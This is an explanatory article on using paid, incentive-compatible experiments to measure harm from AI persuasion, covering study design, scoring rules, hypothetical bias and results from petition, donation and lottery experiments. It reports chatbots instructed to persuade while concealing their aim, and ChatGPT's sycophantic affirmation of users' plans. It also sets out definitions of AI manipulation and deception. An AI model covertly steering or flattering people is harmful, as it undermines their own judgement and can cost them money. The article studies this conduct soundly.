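# Incentive-compatible human experiments as a proxy for real-world harm from AI persuasion

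## What do these experiments measure, and why is a proxy needed?

In incentive-compatible experiments on AI persuasion, paid volunteers talk with an AI system, usually a chatbot, and then make a choice that has real consequences for them, such as giving away part of a cash bonus, investing it, or signing a petition. A task is incentive-compatible when participants do best by reporting or choosing what they really believe or prefer. Researchers run these studies because they worry that AI systems could manipulate people into decisions that harm their finances, health or political judgement. They must not cause such harm just to measure it, so they use a proxy, which is a related measure that stands in for the harm. The proxy may be a shift of opinion, a donation or a signature.

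### One participant's path through a study

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. The second experiment recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them about £12 an hour. Participants answered questions about themselves and rated on a seven-point scale how much they supported a real petition and the organisation behind it. One example is the Electoral Reform Society's petition demanding that seats in parliament match how people vote.

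Software randomly assigns her to one of two kinds of conversation. Four times out of five, she chats with a commercial AI model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which has instructions to get her to sign the petition without revealing that aim. One time in five, the model talks with her about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The chat takes about seven minutes. Afterwards she rates the petition and the organisation a second time, and then she has to choose whether to sign. Signing means entering her name and email address, which go to the campaign. She can break off at any point, and the researchers count only completed signatures. She also decides whether 25 pence goes to the petition's sponsor, to the charity evaluator GiveWell, or to neither. At the end, the researchers debrief her on what the study was about, which matters because the AI had concealed its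 purpose.

### Random assignment and the treatment effect

The volunteer's second rating means little by itself, because people give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Some people would also have signed the petition without any conversation. Researchers use a comparison group to account for both. They assign people to it at random, so the two groups are similar on average in age, politics, generosity and even traits that nobody recorded. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the persuasive conversation caused the difference.

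Suppose 1,000 people take part, 500 in each group. After the persuasive chat, 200 people sign (40%), and after the neutral chat, 125 sign (25%). The treatment effect is the difference, 15 percentage points. Without the comparison group, an observer would credit the AI with all 200 signatures, though about 125 people would have signed anyway. Chance differences between the groups make the estimated effect somewhat uncertain, and with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 21 points.

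Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of signing are 200 to 300 (0.67) after the persuasive chat and 125 to 375 (0.33) after the neutral one, so the odds ratio is 2. The number of signatures rose by a factor of 1.6, so an odds ratio of 2 does not mean that twice as many people signed. Both figures are averages, so we can't tell from them which people the AI persuaded or whether it put a few off.

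A treatment effect also depends on what the comparison group did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also used a neutral chat, which separates the effect of persuasive content from the effect of talking with a chatbot. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gave the comparison group information cards that argued for one side, so its odds ratios measure the effect of an AI conversation relative to reading one-sided material. The same chatbot could show a large effect when compared with the neutral chat but a small one when compared with the cards.

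### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The AI in the petition study tried to persuade people. Whether it also manipulated anyone depends on the definition of manipulation, which varies between researchers. The Google DeepMind researchers use the definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Its broadest term is influence, which includes coercion and persuasion. Coercion is influence through incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of bodily harm. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist, and it can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways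 likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

A chatbot that recommends an investment fund persuades rationally if it sets out the fund's fees and past returns. It manipulates if it plays on a customer's fear of poverty in old age so that she stops comparing offers, even if everything it says is true. It deceives if it tells her that the offer closes tonight when it does not. It would be coercing her if it threatened to publish her private messages unless she invested.

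Real conversations mix these forms. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, uses a different definition, under which an AI system manipulates when it covertly steers someone toward an objective hidden from them. By that standard, the petition chatbot manipulated people even where everything it told them was true. El-Sayed and colleagues would also ask whether it exploited a bias or misrepresented something, though hiding its purpose comes close to misrepresentation.

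*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. The broader usage, which counts manipulation as a kind of persuasion, suits the experiments better, because a signature or a donation doesn't show how the AI obtained it, and the treatment effect combines the effects of fair argument and manipulation.

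### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds, because it is an attempt to get around the person's reasoning. Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against the act, although other considerations can outweigh it. Outcome harm occurs when manipulation changes a person's beliefs or actions in a way that leaves them worse off.

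A harmful process and a harmful outcome can each occur without the other. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an AI system that uses honest arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. Conversely, a chatbot that uses invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting has wronged him, but may have lengthened his life.

To measure process harm, researchers can read transcripts and record how often the AI uses tactics such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. This frequency is the system's propensity to manipulate, and it does not depend on whether the tactics work. To measure outcome harm, they need to know how much the conversation changed people's beliefs or behaviour relative to a comparison group. This change is called efficacy, and the experiments with money and commitments measure it.

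### Why nobody measures outcome harm directly

The most direct way to measure harm from AI persuasion would be to have an AI system try to persuade a thousand people to give up their savings or stop taking their medication, then compare their losses with those of a thousand people it didn't try to persuade. No ethics committee could approve that experiment, which is the main reason Akbulut and colleagues give for choosing milder outcomes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the same limit in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), saying that to study persuasion in real-world settings, researchers might have to run AI-generated disinformation campaigns, with an unacceptable risk of real damage.

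Harm that has already happened outside the laboratory is no substitute for experiments, because it comes without a comparison group. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. Nobody can observe the same six weeks without the chatbot, so an investigator may still form a well-founded view of the case but cannot estimate a treatment effect from it. Comparing heavy chatbot users with people who avoid chatbots would not help much either, since people who confide in a machine for hours a day may have been lonelier or more unwell from the start.

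Even if ethics were no obstacle, harm would still be difficult to measure because whether an outcome is harmful depends on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight, so a researcher would have to know each participant's circumstances before judging any change harmful.

Experiments can still measure effects that come earlier in the sequence and do no lasting damage. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* calls a shift in belief a "measurable proximal effect" of manipulation, meaning one close to the cause. Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. They also argue that small effects matter because a slight harm to each individual may add up to a large one across a society.

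### Four links from a recorded answer to a real harm

To predict harm from such a study, a reader has to accept four things:

1. The recorded answer reflects a real change of mind.
2. The change of mind leads to action.
3. The action leaves the person worse off.
4. The same would happen outside the study.

Participants can change their answers without changing their minds. The most likely reason is the demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher wants and adjust their answers. Anthropic conceded that some of its participants may have reported larger shifts in order to appear persuadable or to follow instructions properly. Comparison with a neutral chat does not remove this error, because a one-sided conversation about a petition strongly hints at the answer the researcher hopes for and a neutral chat does not. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues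 went back to 2,782 people five to ten months after a conversation about UK policy. The AI's effect on attitudes, measured against a neutral chat, had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The researchers argue that an effect which lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness toward the experimenter. That argument is stronger for the 1.9 points that remained than for the 11 that disappeared, which may have been sincere changes of opinion that faded or answers that never reflected a change of opinion.

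The link between opinion and action is weaker than it looks. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence in the petition experiments that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also won the most signatures. People can also act without changing their minds, as when someone who has always agreed with a campaign finally signs its petition. Giving participants a choice with a real stake lets researchers measure the action directly instead of inferring it from an opinion.

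A participant's choice in these experiments does not show whether the action was bad for them. Someone who gives 40 pence of a bonus to Save the Children has less money but may be glad to have given it. Researchers deliberately pick harmless causes and small sums, so none of these studies shows that changing a participant's choice also hurt them. To show that, researchers would need an independent standard of what was good for the participant.

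Studies pay participants for their attention. Conversations with the persuaders in the expert study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily reproduce this outside a study. Simon goes further, arguing that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its study, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Experiments could overstate real-world effects, but they could also understate them, because a participant meets the AI only once, whereas a companion app may talk with its user every day for a year and remember the user's fears.

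### From opinion ratings to choices with stakes

Early studies of AI persuasion measured outcomes near the beginning of this chain. In Anthropic's study of April 2024, people rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument of about 250 words for it, and rated their agreement again. The study had 3,832 participants and used 56 claims on 28 little-discussed topics, such as rules for space exploration. As a control, the researchers showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and these barely changed people's opinions. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the company's strongest model at the time, shifted ratings about as much as arguments by human writers, with no statistically significant difference. Anthropic noted that it did not know whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

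In 2025, studies moved from single texts to conversations and used larger samples. Simon summarises a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and others, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Like earlier studies, it measured opinions. Participants' attitudes moved by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 relative to a control group, and the conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages, depending on the model.

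The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; since extended to work published up to October 2025) separates direct behavioural outcomes from indirect indicators of persuasiveness. Direct outcomes were rare in political research. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the evidence before their petition experiments as almost entirely about attitudes. They collected their first data on real signatures and donations in September 2025. In 2026 other teams reported experiments in which participants could give up part of a bonus for a charity, an investment or a health product. Some of those options were fictitious, which participants learned only at the debriefing.

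A further experiment shows that people can rate advice as more convincing without a detectable difference in what they choose. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The ChatGPT group found the advice much more convincing than the human-advice group did, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A researcher who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the AI had more influence over the decision.

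However, the AI in this experiment was an adviser with no instructions to push the donation up or down, so the result does not show what a chatbot instructed to change donations would have achieved. The groups were also small, at roughly 140 people each, so the figures are compatible with AI advice having lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

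## What makes a measurement of belief or behaviour incentive-compatible?

In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants could call their adviser convincing without losing any money, but giving away part of the prize reduced what they would receive if they won. Economists trust an answer more when the respondent's money depends on it, and since the 1970s they have worked out what conditions a task must meet for its answers to be trustworthy.

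A task is incentive-compatible only if answering honestly is better for the participant than any other option. A volunteer paid a flat £12 an hour earns the same whatever she answers, so the payment gives her no reason to tell the truth, though she may well do so out of decency or habit.

### The conditions

The conditions come mostly from Vernon Smith, a pioneer of experimental economics. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980), Smith required that real people make real decisions about things of real value. His method, induced value, gives a worthless object value by making it redeemable for money. For example, a researcher might promise a buyer in a laboratory market $3 for a token. The buyer should then be willing to pay any price below $3 and none above, so the researcher knows what the token is worth to her without asking. Smith answered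 the complaint that this is artificial by arguing that company shares, too, are worth having only for the claims to money that come with them.

Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes on Smith's work, lists the conditions. The participant's reward must depend on what she does, and she must know and understand how. A fee for turning up doesn't meet this condition. The reward must also outweigh the effort of deciding, which is why Smith paid traders in his markets a commission of 5 cents per deal on top of their profits. In persuasion experiments, the participant needs to believe that her choices will have the stated consequences, which the first condition only implies. If she suspects that the researchers will pocket her donation, she is not really deciding whether to help the charity.

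Charity experiments deliberately give up another of Smith's conditions. He kept each participant's earnings private so that envy and generosity would not affect the choices, but donation experiments study generosity. The researcher also no longer knows the right answer. She can tell that paying $4 for a $3 token is a mistake, but not whether 40 pence is the wrong amount to give to Save the Children. She can only design the task so that participants have no reason to choose any amount except the one they prefer.

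### Paying for beliefs about checkable facts

Paying people to report their beliefs truthfully is easiest when the correct answer will later be known. Suppose a chatbot tries to convince people that unemployment will rise next quarter, and a researcher wants to know how likely a participant now thinks this is. The participant reports a probability r between 0 and 1. When the official figures appear, the researcher pays her 1 − (x − r)² pounds, where x is 1 if unemployment rose and 0 if it did not. This is the quadratic scoring rule. The table shows what four possible reports would earn someone who believes the chance is 0.7.

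| Report (r) | Payment if unemployment rises | Payment if it does not | Average payment at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £0.75 | £0.75 | £0.75 |
| 0.7 | £0.91 | £0.51 | £0.79 |
| 0.9 | £0.99 | £0.19 | £0.75 |
| 1.0 | £1.00 | £0.00 | £0.70 |

The honest report earns 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 on average, more than any other report. Honest reporting also earns the most at every other belief. If p is the participant's true belief and r is her report, her average payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Her report affects only the last term, so her average payment is highest when r equals p.

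The researcher has to square the error, because deducting its plain size would pay people to exaggerate. Under a payment of 1 − |x − r|, the same participant would earn 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1.0.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) used a simpler payment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. They asked people to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user in problems about risk, patience and sharing, and paid a bonus if the prediction came close enough to GPT-4o's average choice. The bonus gave people a reason to offer their best guess, although a single guess does not show how sure they were. On average, the predictions were closer to human participants' choices than to GPT-4o's.

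### Rules that are truthful in theory and distort answers in practice

In the table, an honest report earns on average only 4 pence more than a report of 0.9 or 0.5. A report of 0.5 guarantees 75 pence, while an honest report may earn only 51, so a participant who dislikes risk may prefer to report 0.5. Economists long suspected that risk aversion was the reason when reports bunched toward 50%. Their remedy was the binarized scoring rule, which uses the same formula but pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. A report that would have earned 91 pence now earns a 91% chance of, say, $8. Anyone who wants the prize should then report honestly, however she feels about risk.

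In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report honestly when honesty gives them the best chance of winning a prize. They showed undergraduates in Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, told them the chance that a random draw would select the red one, for example 8 in 10, and asked them to report that chance. The researchers counted any other answer as false. One group of about 60 students could see how each possible report would change their chances of winning, and 41.5% of their reports were false. Another group of 60 learned only that honest reporting gave them the best chance of the prize, and 21.7% of their reports were false.

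The payoffs made reports closer to 50% attractive. When the chance of red was 80%, reporting 70% lowered a student's overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but raised it from 36% to 51% if the urn was blue. That trade appeals to people who like to hedge, and to people who have trouble combining the two probabilities. One student stuck to 50% at first because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. A calculator that combined the probabilities reduced false reports only to 32.5%, a fall that could have been due to chance. Danz and colleagues found no sign that students who disliked risk misreported more often, so risk aversion does not explain the pattern.

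This bias would make persuasion look weaker than it is. If everyone reports a figure halfway between their true belief and 50%, a chatbot that moves people from 20% to 80% will seem to have moved them from 35% to 65%, half the real effect. A distorted measure can also change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition, in which men had been more confident than women about their performance. They found the same gap when they hid the numbers, but not when they showed the numbers.

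The problem extends beyond the binarized rule. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed tests of the most popular ways of paying for beliefs and concluded that their incentives discourage honest reports. Payment can still be useful. The students who reported most accurately also had $8 at stake and knew that honesty served them best. They lacked only the payment arithmetic, and just one of the 60 asked for it afterwards. The case for elaborate payment is weaker in online studies. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a blog summary of a comparison of methods, reports that simply asking people may be as accurate as the complex paid procedures, and cheaper.

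### Opinions have no answer key

Scoring rules, which pay people for accurate predictions, do not help with most of the questions in persuasion studies. If a participant rates her support for proportional representation at 65 out of 100, no later event will show whether that rating was accurate, so the researcher cannot calculate an error or pay her for keeping it small. Paying her according to the rating itself would only encourage her to report a higher or lower number.

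Researchers can pay participants for accurate beliefs about related facts, such as how many seats a party would have won under a different voting system. But two people can agree on those facts and still disagree on the policy because they want different things from a parliament. Economists have also proposed schemes that pay for an opinion according to how it compares with other participants' answers and predictions. Those schemes reward honesty only if people's opinions shape their guesses about others' opinions in the way the theory assumes.

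Researchers therefore observe whether participants will give up money, time or privacy for a cause, instead of asking how much they support it. Signing a real petition, for example, requires a name and an email address. Stating an intention does not meet this standard, because participants can say they intend to donate without giving anything up. Noels and colleagues put intentions and actions in a single outcome category in their survey, so a study in that category may not have observed anyone giving anything up.

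### Measuring willingness to pay

If a researcher asks someone what a food supplement is worth to her and then charges her that amount, she does better to name a low figure. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which takes its name from the three researchers who published it in 1964, removes that temptation:

1. The participant states the highest price she would pay.
2. The researcher draws a price at random, for example between £0 and £10.
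3. If the drawn price is no higher than her figure, she buys at the drawn price. If it is higher, she keeps her money and gets nothing.

The figure she states determines whether she buys the supplement, but the draw sets the price. Suppose the supplement is worth £6 to her. If she says £8 and the draw is £7, she has to pay £7 for something worth £6. If she says £4 and the draw is £5, she misses the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to her. Saying £6 avoids both mistakes. A persuasion study would then compare the average figure in each of its two groups.

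Small errors cost her little here too. If every price between £0 and £10 is equally likely, she gains £1.80 on average by giving an honest figure and £1.75 by giving one that is £1 too high or too low. The procedure is also easy to misunderstand. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) studied a version that measures beliefs and found more false reports when participants saw the incentives, which she attributed to misunderstanding. Participants spent as much time on the task whether or not they saw the incentives, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

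### Splitting a bonus, staking it and drawing one choice

Dividing a bonus with a charity is much easier to grasp. The researcher credits the participant with £1, lets her talk to the chatbot and asks how much she wants to donate. The charity receives that amount and she keeps the rest. She gets the division she likes best by choosing it, and she has no probabilities to combine. But the amount does not show why she gave. She may believe in the charity, enjoy feeling generous or hope to please the researcher, and the only deterrent to the last motive is that acting on it costs her money.

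In a staking task, the participant decides how much of her bonus to put into an investment or a bet. She keeps the rest and receives a return that depends on the result. Suppose each pound staked pays back £2.50 on success and nothing on failure. Someone indifferent to risk should stake everything if she thinks success is more than 40% likely, and nothing if she thinks it is less likely. A chatbot that raised her estimate from 35% to 45% would move her stake from nothing to everything, but raising it from 45% to 90% would not change her stake. People who dislike risk may stake something in between. The amount then reflects both how likely they think success is and how much risk they will accept, and a chatbot can raise it by changing either.

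Researchers often want several choices from each participant. Paying for all of them is expensive, and it lets people balance one choice against another, for instance by giving generously to the first charity and keeping everything afterwards. Researchers usually solve this by carrying out only one choice, drawn at random at the end. Any choice may be the one that counts, so the participant does best to treat each as if it were the only one.

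Researchers can also randomly select which participants to pay, instead of which choices to pay for, as Maier and colleagues did with their lottery. This keeps the prize large at little expense, but it reduces each participant's expected stake. If only one of the roughly 420 people who made the donation decision won the £97, each pound promised to charity cost a participant less than a quarter of a penny on average.

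### How hypothetical and real choices differ

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has real consequences. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) summarises several reviews of it. In one review, hypothetical stakes changed the typical answer on at least one measure in 26 of 36 studies. In another, only two of 35 studies of willingness to pay reported no bias. The bias is especially severe when people say what they would pay for public goods such as environmental protection, with estimates ranging from 35% to 200%. But several recent studies found no statistically significant difference between real and hypothetical stakes on tests of reasoning, patience or willingness to take risks.

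Hypothetical pay also motivates people less than real pay. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026), in *Real incentives really matter*, found that it increased effort a little, but far less than real pay did, even when they enormously inflated the hypothetical sums.

Economists have also argued that real money reduces random variation by making people decide more carefully. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) ran an online experiment in which 1,195 people divided a sum between themselves and someone else. But the hypothetical divisions varied less than the real ones because they clustered around an equal split. The pattern held in a second experiment with £5 at stake. If people already give half when the money is hypothetical, a persuasive chatbot may have less room to increase their generosity.

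For persuasion experiments, though, the size of the average donation is not what matters most. The researcher compares two groups, and a bias that raises both by the same amount cancels out. Suppose that with real money people give 20 pence after a neutral chat and 30 pence after a persuasive one. If imaginary money adds 15 pence in both groups, the treatment effect is still 10 pence. If it adds 15 pence after the neutral chat and 30 pence after the persuasive one, the effect becomes 25 pence. Fitzgerald expresses this as an equation:

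Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S) + error

In the donation example, Y is the amount given, D is 1 for people who had the persuasive chat and 0 for the others, and S is 1 if the money is imaginary and 0 if it is real. The chat's effect is β₁ with real money and β₁ + β₃ with imaginary money, so using imaginary money distorts the effect only if β₃ differs from zero. To estimate β₃, researchers need four groups, one for each combination of chat and stakes. Most studies of hypothetical bias have only two groups, one with real money and one with imaginary money, so they cannot show whether imaginary money distorts a treatment effect.

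When stakes are imaginary, a large bias in average behaviour is not a reliable guide to the bias in a treatment effect. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both a treatment and whether the stakes were real. In one, participants divided €5 that started either in their own envelope or in another person's. Imaginary money raised the average transfer by about 9 percentage points and lowered the effect of the starting envelope by 9.5 points. In another, on buying yogurt, imaginary money made a purchase 18 points more likely but changed the effect of a virtual-reality shop by only about 5 points. Both estimates of the change in treatment effect were too imprecise to rule out no change.

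*Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compares hypothetical scenarios with five field studies of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. The scenarios predicted the direction of the effects correctly but their size imprecisely. An unpaid study of AI persuasion may therefore help show whether an AI can influence people, but it is weak evidence of how much.

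### Paying the target or the persuader

Researchers may also call a study "incentivised" because they paid the persuader, but this serves a different purpose from paying the participant. In a quiz where a human persuader argues for a particular answer, paying the participant for correct answers gives her a reason to follow only advice she finds credible, so her final answer is sincere. Paying the persuader for every answer that changes gives the persuader a reason to try hard. That matters for a fair comparison between humans and AI, because an unmotivated human is easy to beat. An AI persuader needs no bonus, since its instructions give it the goal. But if only the persuader earns a bonus, the participant can agree out of politeness without losing money.

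### Real consequences and believed ones

In some experiments, participants give money to a charity or put it into a fund that the researchers have invented. Whether the task is still incentive-compatible depends on how strictly one reads the definition. On a looser reading, participants only need to believe that their choices have the stated consequences. A participant who is certain that her 40 pence will help to buy a mosquito net has the same reason to choose sincerely whether or not anyone ever buys one. On a stricter reading, the reward must actually depend on the choice, and participants must know how. A task with an invented charity does not meet this requirement, because what participants are told about the reward is false. It may still work just as well as a task with a real charity, but only for participants who believe what they are told.

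Part of the transaction may still be real. If the researchers deduct the gift from the participant's bonus, she loses money, and only the benefit to others is missing. If they refund everyone at the end, her choice has no lasting consequence.

Most experimental economists reject deception, chiefly because it can weaken the incentives in other researchers' later experiments. Participants who learn at a debriefing that a charity was invented may doubt the next researcher, even if that researcher is telling the truth. Some economics journals refuse to publish experiments that use deception. Economists tend to object less to withholding information, such as the hypothesis, than to making false statements, such as inventing a charity.

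Psychologists more often weigh deception against what they can learn from a study. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception if the value of the study justifies it, no non-deceptive design is feasible and participants learn the truth afterwards. The case for deception has some force in persuasion research, because an invented health product lets researchers observe a costly choice without exposing anyone to a dangerous product. Some economists now also favour weighing the drawbacks of deception against its benefits, especially for online studies. Online participants move between experiments from many disciplines, so a single laboratory can do little to preserve their trust by being honest.

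Telling participants the truth does not guarantee that they will believe it either. Maier and colleagues told everyone that their study involved no deception, yet only 64% of the people who discussed their donation with another participant believed that they had talked to a human. Because the researchers had asked about this, they could check that excluding the doubters did not change the result for donations.

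It also matters what participants are deceived about. The petition chatbot's hidden aim did not make signing any less consequential, because the campaigns really received the signatures.

### A sincere choice can still be a harmful one

An incentive-compatible task shows what a participant wants at the moment of choosing, even if a chatbot has just changed what she wants by lying to her. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells the buyer of the food supplement that it prevents heart disease, raising the most she would pay from £6 to £8. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, her honest answer is £8, and she may end up paying £7.50 for a product that does not do what she bought it for. If the claim had been true, the researcher would have recorded the same £8, but the buyer would have got a bargain.

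Scoring rules are a partial exception, because beliefs can be judged against the outcome. If an event really has a 70% chance and a chatbot persuades someone to lower her estimate from 70% to 20%, the chatbot has caused a measurable loss of 25 pence, since her average payment falls from 79 pence to 54.

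## Does AI change how people spend real money?

In two 2026 experiments, researchers instructed AI systems to change what people did with real money or goods, and the systems did so. Claude Opus 4.6 raised gifts to Save the Children by 21 pence in the pound, and shopping chatbots more than doubled the share of people who picked a sponsored book. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT was given no such instructions, and it had no detectable effect on giving. The experiments also differ in their stakes, comparison groups and size, any of which might explain the different results.

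### An AI fundraiser against professionals

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments. The first three measured opinions on ten questions of UK policy. On a 100-point scale, the AI's advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public, 5.6 over the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 4.6 over elite competitive debaters and 5.9 over professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, but the gap disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The researchers therefore link the advantage to the number of factual claims the AI makes in a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down.

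The fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the most successful could win prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.6 to compete against them because it had performed most consistently in the earlier experiments.

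Software randomly assigned 2,888 people recruited through Prolific to one of three text chats: 1,528 talked with Claude, 1,019 with a canvasser and 341 with an AI that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive chats lasted a median of ten minutes. Afterwards, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children and kept the rest.

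The researchers instructed Claude to use a single strategy, which was to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. They call this "impact-efficacy" information and chose it because it had worked in the petition experiments.

Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The difference between them was 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and Claude's donors gave about 13 pence more each. Claude's effect was roughly three times the canvassers', but this ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence, because the canvassers' effect may have been close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

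The neutral chat did not ask anyone for money, so the 21.3 pence includes whatever people would have given after any appeal for the charity. People may also have given more because they could tell that a donation was wanted (a demand effect). Both problems are smaller in the comparison with the canvassers, who appealed for the same charity and made it just as plain that they wanted a donation. The 14.7 pence is therefore better evidence that Claude persuaded people with what it wrote.

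This does not show that Claude is a better fundraiser than a canvasser in the street. The canvassers had to work by text, which removed any advantage they get from meeting a donor in person. They also could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply.

Participants' ratings of their conversation partners do not explain why Claude did better. They rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. Its largest lead was 15 points, for helping people form a concrete plan to give, compared with 10 points for the prescribed facts about impact. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that people who felt convinced rated their partner higher on everything.

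About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 bonus and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect of either Claude or the canvassers, and the difference between the two was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. This fading matters less for money than for opinions, because people who have made a payment don't get it back when the persuasion wears off.

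### An adviser without a target

The lottery experiment had 572 participants, about 150 of whom were advisers. The 144 people who discussed the £97 prize with ChatGPT-5.5 gave £25.80 on average. The 150 who discussed it with another participant gave an average of £28.30, and the 129 who decided alone gave an average of £30.40.

The instructions to ChatGPT only described the lottery, gave the example of a winner called Alice who keeps £50 and donates £47, and asked the model to stay on the subject. The human advisers read almost the same text.

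The published *t* value is enough to work out what the experiment can rule out. A *t* value is a difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment. The people with AI advice gave £4.60 less than those with none, and the *t* value was −1.59:

- Standard error = 4.60 ÷ 1.59 ≈ £2.89
- 95% interval = −4.60 ± 1.97 × 2.89 ≈ −£10.30 to +£1.10

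If ChatGPT's advice made people more generous on average, the interval suggests that it probably raised donations by little more than £1 at most, or about 1% of the prize. But the interval also includes a fall of £10, a third of what people gave without advice. Maier and colleagues calculated that their data were only 2.4 times as likely if advice had no effect as under the alternative they tested, which is weak evidence of no effect. The full title of their paper ends "but neither changes incentivised behaviour", which is a stronger claim than the figures support, because they show only that the experiment did not detect a change.

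A fall in donations would not be surprising. The researchers ran the experiment partly because they feared that a chatbot might give people excuses to keep the money. Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which is known as sycophancy. In the transcripts, ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone.

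The comparison with the group that decided alone has a further weakness, because only people in the two advice groups stated a provisional amount before the chat. Any difference could therefore come partly from having named a figure beforehand. The comparison between AI and human advisers does not have this problem, and adjusting for the provisional amounts makes it more precise because they closely predicted the final ones. Even with that adjustment, the researchers found no significant difference (*p* = 0.198).

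People may have found ChatGPT's advice more convincing because there was more of it. ChatGPT wrote about 525 words per conversation, eight times as many as the human advisers, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. However, advice can be convincing without changing a decision, especially if it mostly confirms what the person already wanted to do.

Maier and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the amounts the advisers suggested. ChatGPT suggested an amount in 64% of its conversations and human advisers in 33% of theirs, but the average suggestions were almost the same, at £36.70 and £35.90. This helps explain why the two groups gave similar sums, but not why neither gave more than people without advice, who gave £30.40 on average. Since both average suggestions were higher than that, people evidently did not just adopt the amount they heard.

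ChatGPT's suggestions also depended on the conversation. When the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, with no participant involved, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, its advice was more moderate and closer to what they were already considering. Someone who had tested only the model by itself would have expected it to urge every participant to donate the full amount.

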